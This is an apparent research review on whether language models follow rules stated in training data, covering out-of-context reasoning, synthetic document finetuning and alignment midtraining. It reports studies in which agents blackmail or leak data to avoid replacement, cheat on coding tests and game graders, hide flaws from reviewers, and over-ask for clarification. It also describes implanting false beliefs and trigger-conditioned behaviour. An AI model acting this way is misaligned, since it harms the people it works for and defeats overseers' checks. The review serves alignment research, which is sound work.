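Results from small models trained on random facts could understate what commercial models can do. In tests from January 2026, several large models answered questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" without writing any reasoning. The questions combined facts that were unlikely to appear together, and guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent.

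| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got these scores with a meaningless count from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without the count, Gemini scored 46 percent on two hops and Opus 17 percent. The extra tokens let the networks do more computation, which the rows of dots had not done for the small models in the biography experiments. Gemini's figures are slightly uncertain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. The test had to suppress it indirectly and may have missed some hidden reasoning.

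Models still combine facts learned in pretraining less reliably than facts given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. The models combined two Wikidata facts from memory 37 to 64 percent of the time, even though they could recall each fact individually. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and among 16 distracting chains, the models succeeded 100 percent of the time. On questions that required four or more facts, accuracy from memory was 12 percent or less.

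Having the facts in the prompt does not always help this much. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of random connections among 50 to 60 labelled points, the models correctly named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested newly pretrained models on much simpler questions, about birth years. Only transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent on two-step questions. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. An agent halfway through a task usually has far more unrelated text than that in its context.

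The most capable recent model on questions of this kind appears to be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a looped transformer. One question in an informal set of 24 was which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time without written reasoning, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 percent of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only by the river that flows through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20 percent and Sol zero. These results fit the idea that loops help with chained recall, although Astra also differs from Sol in other ways.

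Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the amount of training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

The results on large models show that they can combine two facts from pretraining without writing out the intermediate step. These results don't contradict the failure with invented couples, because none of them tested statements that a model learned after pretraining.

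### Familiar things and coined categories

None of these researchers taught a model a rule, so what follows about rules is inference. A new rule about a familiar kind of thing, such as customer records, resembles the mixed case. The company adds one new statement about a term that appeared in thousands of other contexts during training, much as Balesni and colleagues added a fact about Nadia to what Llama had already learned about Scala. A model might therefore sometimes apply the rule without writing out any intermediate steps.

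A rule about a newly coined category looks more like the case in which the models failed. Suppose one training document states that Class K material may leave the network only with the security office's approval, and another states that payroll exports are Class K. An agent about to send a payroll export has to recall that the export is Class K, and then that Class K material needs approval. Both facts are new to the model, and the term that connects them, "Class K", appears nowhere else in its training data. All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested scored at chance when they had to combine two new facts learned separately, unless they wrote out the middle term.

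The mixed case is an imperfect comparison for rules because the newly learned fact, Nadia's favourite language, was the first step and the familiar fact about Scala was the second. An agent applying a rule usually starts with old knowledge, which it uses to work out what kind of thing it is dealing with, and then needs the newly learned rule for the second step. Balesni and colleagues did not test that order. The standard models that Zhang and colleagues trained failed at it when the second fact had only been stated in training, which is also true of a rule that appears there purely as a statement.

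Much therefore depends on whether the middle term already appears in the text the model is given. If a folder's manifest says "customer records", those words enter the network at the first layer, so the model needs only one lookup to reach the rule. Otherwise the network has to form the category internally and then use it to find the rule, as it must with the supplier's country.

There are also reasons to expect models to use rules better than trivia. Balesni and colleagues note that the facts that matter for safety may be more prominent in a model's weights than a fictional spouse's birthplace. A developer can also repeat a rule in thousands of documents. In the January 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 percent when the facts were better known. But a model may recall a fact easily and still be unable to reason with it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before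 Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only repeat. Testing whether a simple linear readout could find a fact in the network before fine-tuning predicted the fact's usefulness better than testing whether the model could recall it.

Like the questions in the biography experiments, a two-hop question gives the model a cue that an agent doesn't get. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" mentions both relations the model needs, first the marriage and then the birthplace.

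## Fine-tuning on descriptions of how a model behaves

The models in the biography and two-hop experiments only had to answer questions about facts, whereas a rule requires a model to act in a certain way. To test this, researchers fine-tune a model on sentences about how a chatbot behaves, without any examples of the behaviour, and check whether the model then behaves that way. A sentence such as "Pangolin answers in German" is a harmless example of a stated rule.

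### Seven chatbots and no examples

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of them. All the models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Each test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, such as what the weather was like, without mentioning the chatbot's task. The model had to write the chatbot's reply.

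The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2 percent without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Training on 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17 percent. Varied wording had also helped in the biography experiments. Accuracy reached 37 percent when the training data also included 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots. In these demonstrations, the chatbot recalled its description ("I am Oryx, so I must respond in French") and then acted on it. Without paraphrases, the demonstrations did not improve accuracy.

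The average of 37 percent conceals large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Llama-1, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Names the sentiment of a text | 10% | 35% |
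| Kakapo | Extracts a name from a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's task is close to recall, because the descriptions contain the sentence the model has to produce. For Raccoon and Aardvark, the input is a lone adjective or country, which narrows down what the task might be. For Pangolin and Albatross, the model has to avoid giving its usual answer to an ordinary question, and both models failed at this. A model has to do something similar to follow a safety rule that forbids the obvious next step.

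The scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 5 to 42 percent for the largest GPT-3. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but acting on them was much harder.

Accuracy rose with size, from 10 percent for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37 percent for the largest. But larger models are also better at these tasks when the description is in the prompt. Evans (2023) estimated in a talk on this research, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, that the ability to act on descriptions from training improved little with size after accounting for that advantage.

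In a two-hop version, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by the company Latent. Separate documents connected Latent with Pangolin. The best model scored 9 percent. Most of the successes came from the German task, which GPT-3 models performed on most questions under one particular prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this result, since no document that mentioned Latent also mentioned German.

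A description that seldom affects a model's behaviour can still affect what the model learns in later training. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German. Models that had never seen the descriptions of Pangolin did not discover the German bonus, while those that had seen them were writing 88 percent of their reviews in German after 500 training steps. The latter then also began to use some German under other chatbots' names, so the rewards had partly made a behaviour described for one chatbot into a general habit.

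In all of these tests, the prompt asked the model to respond as a particular chatbot, and the model was supposed to show the described behaviour from the first word of its reply. An agent in the middle of a clean-up job is not asked to respond as a particular chatbot.

### Statements that contradict the demonstrations

A production model also learns from demonstrations, which may teach it to act differently from what a stated rule requires. Meinke and Evans (2023) created such a conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant always helped with broken objects and always refused medical questions about body parts. The training data also included standalone statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the demonstrations. When trained on the demonstrations alone, the model typically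 gave a 1 percent probability to starting its reply to a medical question with "Sure", the word that began every helpful answer.

To measure the effect of the statements, Meinke and Evans compared the odds of helping in a model M trained on both kinds of data with the odds in a model D trained only on demonstrations:

effect = s × [log(p_M(help) / p_M(refuse)) − log(p_D(help) / p_D(refuse))]

Here, s is +1 if the statements favour helping and −1 if they favour refusing, so a positive effect means the model moved in the stated direction. The average effect was 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1 percent chance of helping to just under 2 percent (Meinke and Evans give 3 percent).

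The statements had more influence in a task about teachers. In one version, the demonstrations were short profiles in which 80 percent of teachers from European countries were men. The profiles left out one country, such as Italy, and the statements described its teachers as nearly all women. The average effect was 0.52 for the largest GPT-3 and 1.46 for Llama 2 7B. Starting from 20 percent women, these effects would raise the share to about 30 and 52 percent, whereas a model that followed the statements would reach roughly 90 percent. Even the smallest GPT-3, with less than 1/400 as many weights as the largest, showed an effect of 0.31.

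A sceptic could object that a sentence containing "Italy" and "female" simply makes the word "female" more likely after "Italy". Meinke and Evans tested this in four ways:

- They asked for profiles of teachers from the capital city instead of the country.
- They trained on statements that named only the country's largest cities, then asked about the country.
- They replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women".
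- They put the teacher's name before the gender in the profiles, so that the model had to choose a suitable name first.

The effect usually shrank but stayed positive in every test. Most of the results were statistically significant, so matching identical words cannot explain the effect.

A model could still apply a stated rule by loosely associating related ideas. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that out-of-context reasoning works by associating concepts, even causally unrelated ones, and that it produces both correct and false inferences. A rule learned this way could spread to the wrong cases. For example, if most memos about an agent asking for approval to delete customer records also mentioned the Berlin office, the agent might start asking for approval to delete anything from Berlin.

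### From a case to the description that fits it

The Pangolin prompts contain the chatbot's name, which also appears in the training descriptions. An agent looking at a column called client_id may see no word in common with the relevant description. It has to recognize that the description applies to the column.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested inference in this direction in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. They then gave each model a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the three chatbots, and asked the model for its name and behaviour.

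After one or more German replies, GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it had seen no replies. It did not reliably identify the other two, and seeing replies with many words that began with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. German is much easier to notice than frequent initial vowels, so these results suggest that a model may connect a case with a description only when the relevant feature is conspicuous.

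Imran and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with a vowel. The version that had already learned the description of Axolotl reached 50 percent after four rounds, while the version without it needed all seven.

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success with Pangolin. GPT-4o may have inferred the description "answers in German" from the replies and then used it to look up the name. Alternatively, training may have stored the name and the description so close together that German text activated both. They point out that association alone would not let a model say which chatbot did *not* write the replies. Association is also not enough to apply rules with exceptions. For example, a model that only links "customer records" with "approval" could not apply a rule that waives approval when the customer has requested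 the deletion.

### Disposition or rule

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without the model looking anything up. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning on examples of risky or safe choices. In earlier research, models trained on such examples described themselves as risky or cautious, although no training example used those labels.

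Wang and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights, so they could isolate what fine-tuning contributed to the network's internal activity. Apart from its sign and size, this contribution was nearly the same at every word they examined, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the network's activity towards a general concept. When they translated the safety-trained model's vector into words, the closest matches included "lowering" and "cautious". Training a single vector directly, in place of the added weights, worked as well or better.

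These models learned from examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about stated rules. But training a model on thousands of sentences about approval and irreversible harm might make it more cautious in a similar way. The agent would then stop at archive_07 because it had become hesitant about deleting anything. Such shifts can be very broad. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training on insecure code or risky financial advice made models misaligned in many unrelated areas, and that training on nineteenth-century bird names made a model generally act as if it were from that century.

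A fair test therefore has to measure how much training changes the model's behavior, both in cases the rule covers and in similar cases it doesn't. Suppose a model that hasn't been trained on the rule stops before deleting an old folder 20 percent of the time, whatever the folder contains. After training, it stops 70 percent of the time for folders with customer records and 60 percent of the time for other folders. Training added 50 percentage points for the covered folders and 40 for the rest, so only 10 points are specific to the rule. A rule that requires a bold action, such as deleting a customer's records within 30 days of a request, would separate the explanations even better, because general caution would not make an agent do that.

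The experiments on descriptions partly pass this test. In each run, Meinke and Evans used statements that favoured helping for half of the selected items and refusing for the other half. An equal shift in the log odds of every item would have counted as positive for one half and negative for the other, averaging zero, so the measured effect of 0.58 must depend on which items the statements named. A constant shift also could not make one model give antonyms as Raccoon and calling codes as Aardvark. Evans reports a preliminary experiment with a Llama model trained on statements that a trick prompt earns high scores from automated judges. The model tried the trick 4 percent of the time, and never when the prompt said that a human would judge.

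However, even conditional behaviour can have a simple cause. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose the risky option only when a trigger was present. Adding a fixed vector at the last word of every prompt was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changed which earlier words the model attended to, so it had an effect only when the trigger was present. The model could not reliably report that it had a trigger, so this case does not show whether a fixed vector could also support that kind of self-knowledge.

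### During training or while answering

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer on the subject, Evans (2026) describes two ways a model might draw a conclusion from a stated rule. It may retrieve the premises from its weights and combine them while answering, or it may combine them during training and later retrieve only the conclusion. Both could happen in the same model. Evans assumes that two-hop questions involve inference while answering, whereas some generalisations from many examples form partly during training.

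The two accounts lead to different predictions about the server task. A model that relied on conclusions it reached in training would have none about archive_07 itself, because only the manifest shows what the folder contains. At most, it could have worked out in advance that tables with client_id columns usually hold customer records and therefore need approval. It would then do well with foreseeable kinds of data and badly with unusual ones. Any statement has far more consequences than a model could work out beforehand, and Evans suggests that some training signal may have to determine which ones it derives.

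A model that combined premises while answering could handle a folder unlike any in its training data. But it would need enough layers for each lookup, so it should fail more often the more inferences it has to make without writing them down. Evans considers it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred premises in sequence this way. Writing down the intermediate conclusions should help such a model a great deal.

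For short chains, the best evidence favours inference while answering. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo, a model with seven billion weights, on new facts that it had to combine with facts it had already learned. In one dataset, the new fact came first in the chain. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then had to infer that people in his city speak Japanese. In the other dataset, where the new fact came second, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. An agent needs this second order to apply a new rule to a familiar kind of thing, and Balesni and colleagues did not test it.

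Feng and colleagues recorded how many wrong options the model ranked above the correct answer. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen so that training could not change them.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

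A pretrained model can use a newly stated fact as the second step, though with ordinary fine-tuning it did so less reliably than when the fact came first. Whenever some layers were free to change, the model recalled the new facts perfectly, but whether it could use them depended on where the network had stored them. If a rule were stored only in the early layers, an agent could recall it in every test and still be unable to use it after working out what kind of folder it was looking at.

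Feng and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", so that the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the facts before their consequences, or on both mixed together, could later draw the same type of inference from new facts. Models trained on the consequences first were much worse at this, although they had learned the same sentences. They still showed some ability, which Feng and colleagues could not explain, so inference while answering may not fully explain the results.

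On either account, the model has to assign the folder to the right category. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* tests how models extend a new fact across a category they already know. A model that learns that the emblem of Paris and other European places in a fictional novel is a crab should give Munich a crab too. Across 70 such relations, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 within each model) with how easily a simple classifier could read the category from the network before fine-tuning. When the models made mistakes, their answers matched the classifier's guesses more often than they matched the answers the original model gave when asked directly. The models learned from examples, but if the same holds for rules taught as statements, an agent could correctly say that a table contains customer data and still fail to treat it as customer data while working.

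## Training on documents that state and explain the rules

Berglund and colleagues described each of their chatbots in single sentences. A developer can instead spread a rule through thousands of longer texts, some explaining it and others only mentioning it. In *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model writes many articles, memos and papers that treat a chosen claim as true, and the developer trains the target model to predict their text, as in pretraining. Several teams have used this method to teach rules and values and tested the resulting models as agents.

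### From a claim to forty thousand documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, developed their version of the method to implant factual claims, including false ones. For the rule about customer records, the process might look like this:

1. The developer writes a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It might describe a company whose assistant never deletes customer records without written approval, the accident that led to this rule, and the people who can give approval.
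2. A language model summarises the description as a set of key facts, such as "a verbal yes is not enough".
3. For each key fact, the model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as a staff handbook, an auditor's report or a complaint on an internal forum.
4. It turns each kind into several specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and revises every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
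6. The developer mixes the documents with ordinary text and trains the target model on the mixture.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision made the method much more effective. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that documents worked much better at implanting a claim when they were consistent with the universe context and clearly restated the claim. Realism mattered much less, and it made almost no difference whether the people and institutions in a document were famous, invented or missing. They mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these two precautions,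 the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

Documents of this kind often include examples of the rule being followed, though not in the form of a conversation. An auditor's report, for instance, might praise the assistant for stopping at a folder like archive_07. A model trained on such reports has therefore not learned the rule only from statements. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that documents had less effect without such examples.

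### Using a claim that the question does not mention

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They tested this with open questions and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, one about details and the other offering both the true and the false version. In the most demanding test, the model read full descriptions of both versions and reasoned about which was true.

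Claude 3.5 Haiku passed most of these tests for claims that were not too implausible. For the most implausible claims, the results depended on the test. After training on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but it identified the law as false when given the correct version alongside it.

Slocum and colleagues looked more closely at indirect use by implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The model usually worked from the implanted claim unless the claim was blatantly false. Longer reasoning made almost no difference,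 and for most claims the model kept its position when another model argued against it over four turns.

The variety of the documents strongly affected these results. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on this set answered direct questions about the claim as well as the others did, but were much worse at tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. A developer who tested a model only by asking about a rule would miss this weakness. Paraphrases were enough to make facts retrievable in the biography experiments, but using a claim in another context seems to require more varied text.

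These results are encouraging for stated rules, but the tasks were easier than the server task. A program for an oven needs a temperature, so the task prompts the model to retrieve one, whereas nothing about freeing disk space prompts an agent to think about approval. The scoring also misses some failures. A judge decided whether each response fitted the true or the false version better, and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous responses. A response that used neither temperature would therefore not have counted, whereas an agent that deletes archive_07 without considering the rule has failed. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, not beliefs about how one should act.

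One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the server task. They trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the code below", then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The prompt contained nothing about reviewers' habits, but the model sometimes added these comments, even though it almost always judged the claim false when it saw both versions. So a model can use a statement from training during a task without being reminded of it, even if it doesn't endorse the statement when asked. However, this claim helped the model carry out its instructions, whereas a safety rule usually hinders the task.

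### Two lessons from the same cheeses

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) applied the method to model specs by midtraining models on documents discussing a spec, then fine-tuning them on demonstrations. They reasoned that demonstrations show what an assistant does but not why, so a model can draw the wrong general lesson. The documents are meant to explain why before the model sees the demonstrations.

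Li and colleagues used demonstration conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could infer from these that it should prefer affordable things or American things, or it could learn only the cheese preferences. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

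The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given the documents and ordinary instruction training, but not the cheese conversations, showed the intended preferences more weakly.

The same could happen with demonstrations of an agent pausing before it deletes a customer table. If the documents say the agent pauses to protect customers' privacy, a model trained on them might also pause before emailing the table to a contractor. If they say it pauses because deleted data is hard to restore, the model might send the email but pause before wiping a test server. The cheese experiment shows that explanations can change what a model learns from examples. It is weaker evidence about whether a model notices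 that a rule applies, because each test question asked for a preference or an opinion.

### A threat discovered in the inbox

Li and colleagues also tested agents, using scenarios from earlier research on *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent. While reading messages, it discovers that the company may replace it, and that it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

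The opportunity to do harm thus arises partway through the task, as in the server example. But all the demonstrations were single exchanges between a user and an assistant, without tools. The spec discussed self-preservation at length. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

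The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent misbehaved. In the middle row, the demonstrations included written reasoning based on the spec, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

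Training on the documents and then the demonstrations worked far better than training on either alone. The result for documents alone matters most to the question of whether models use stated rules, and it is discouraging, because reading about the spec was far from enough to produce the same behaviour. Still, the documents apparently helped the models extend simple conversational examples to a very different kind of task, since the demonstrations contained no agents, no email and no threat of replacement that had to be discovered. The documents helped even when the demonstrations had no chain of thought, and that combination beat training only on demonstrations that had one.

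Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. At every number of demonstrations, models trained on the documents misbehaved less than models trained without them. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many without a chain of thought, and 10 times as many with one.

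At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved after training on demonstrations with a chain of thought, whether or not it had also been trained on the documents, so the test was too easy to separate the two methods. Li and colleagues think documents may add little for models that receive a lot of reasoning training, as most leading models now do. They used only one training seed for the scaling experiment, compared with four for the main results.

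The content of the spec may also explain part of the success. The spec addressed the motive that the test was designed to provoke, so a model that had absorbed the spec's attitude to being replaced would have had less reason to misbehave. Such a model could avoid blackmail without noticing, while writing its email, that a rule forbids it.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Anthropic had found the same misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story might.

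They first tried demonstrations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added demonstrations | Training tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to do harm in very similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
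| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the right situation achieved little unless the responses also explained the choice. The advice conversations were far more efficient, although in them the user had to decide and the AI took no action. Kutasov and colleagues generated these conversations from sections of Claude's constitution. In the last step, a model rewrote each response using the relevant section, and without that step the rate was 19 percent. The constitution therefore shaped the demonstrations, but this experiment doesn't test what a model learns from the constitution itself.

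Researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on only a small, generic set of chat transcripts to teach them the format of a conversation. Neither the constitution nor the stories dealt specifically with the blackmail scenario, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This is the best evidence so far that documents can change what an agent does at a step nobody mentioned, without demonstrations of the desired behaviour in the format the agent uses.

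The stories narrated the characters' decisions and the reasons behind them, so they were demonstrations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Part of the fall to 19 percent was therefore probably due to demonstrations rather than statements about how Claude should act.

In a related experiment, midtraining a model with 120 billion weights on text about Anthropic's constitution lowered its blackmail rate by 18.5 percentage points, measured before any training on conversations. The reduction was nearly as large after fine-tuning. The same documents also improved results at first on tests where a user applied pressure or two values conflicted, but that advantage disappeared after fine-tuning.

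Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. They compared many experimental models and found that those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. They conclude that the models had internalised some of the content. But the models also differed in how many documents they were trained on, and training on more could improve recall and behaviour separately. Reinforcement learning also improved factual recall of the constitution without improving scores on the open-ended questions.

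They also found signs that models do not fully treat the description as being about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

When Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a question with the document's content as the answer, models trained on these chats learned the constitution less well, recalling the facts less accurately than models trained on the original documents. Slocum and colleagues had seen a similar disadvantage for chat data, but it disappeared when they trained the model to predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's.

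### Persistence through later training

Developers usually do much more training after training a model on documents, and this could erase the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout. This was a favourable test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also recommend. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

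Other results on whether such effects last are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that later training weakened the effects of documents about AI behaviour but did not eliminate them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the benefit of documents about compassion for animals was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

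A larger test found no lasting benefit on agentic tasks. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. All three then received extensive reasoning training but no safety training. The models still scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. But their average scores did not differ significantly on realistic agentic tests, including impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat.

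These documents were mostly fictional scenarios, though, and did not state or explain a spec, so OpenAI's result is weak evidence against teaching rules through documents. It does show that a model can answer questions in line with the documents it was trained on without behaving any better as an agent.

### Gemini learned to name its traits first

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce the approach with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of desirable traits and used it to generate two kinds of data. The first was forum threads, emails, research papers and similar texts about a world in which Gemini has these traits. The second was conversations in which an assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list.

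They then tested situations unlike the training conversations. In some, the model acted as a therapist for a client with delusions, or talked with an auditor trying to provoke it into violating a trait. In others, it worked as an agent under pressure to break constraints, or faced a threat to its autonomy. The training conversations produced at least a mild improvement on every test, and the documents helped on most, often adding to the benefit of the conversations.

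Training on documents improved the models' recall of the principles before it improved their behaviour. The researchers asked abstract questions, such as which principles a language model should follow, and scored how well the answers matched the list. Documents raised these scores much more than conversations did, but the early models trained on documents did not reliably show the traits in conversation.

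The team needed many weeks to get any positive results from documents, and the early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. This was a problem for the agentic tests because a model that has forgotten how to use tools can't misuse them, and it may invent a reason for not acting that looks like a principled refusal. Starting from a pretrained model that had not yet learned to chat seemed to help.

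The team also observed overgeneralisation. In one early set of conversations, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The researchers suspect that documents can have the same effect, because if nearly every text describes a situation where a trait applies and Gemini shows it, the model can reduce its prediction error by learning to show the trait everywhere. Their most successful document also explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh traits against each other. For the rule about customer records, this suggests including documents in which the assistant correctly deletes a folder without asking anyone.

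### A rule against gaming tests

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) make one of the few comparisons between a rule's effect in simple requests and its effect in longer tasks. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules, which required the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses and favour America. They trained it first on documents, then on demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning with a grader that checked answers against the constitution.

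The models learned the constitution well, nearly always choosing a listed cheese and an American company. One version of the constitution stated that its rules were binding because it assigned them, and a model trained on this version cited the constitution when asked to explain its choices.

Two tests concerned the rule against gaming evaluations. In the simpler one, the prompt revealed a flaw in the grading. For example, the models were asked to write a thank-you note and told that the score would depend on the number of phrases like "grateful". The trained models exploited such flaws less often than the original model. In the other test, an agent had to fix software, but the tests it had to pass contradicted the task, so it could pass them only by cheating. The trained models cheated about as often as the original in this test.

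So the same rule changed behaviour when the request described the opportunity, but not when the opportunity was part of a coding task. We would expect this if the agents had trouble recognising when the rule applied. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the coding tasks also differed in other ways from the single questions used in training, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the constitution. They also didn't determine whether the agents overlooked the rule or disregarded it.

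The training did not reduce agentic misalignment either. Two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. The results for Qwen were very different. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' spec discussed an AI's fear of replacement in detail, while this constitution contained only a general rule against causing serious harm. The models and training methods differed too, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

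### A rule or a general disposition

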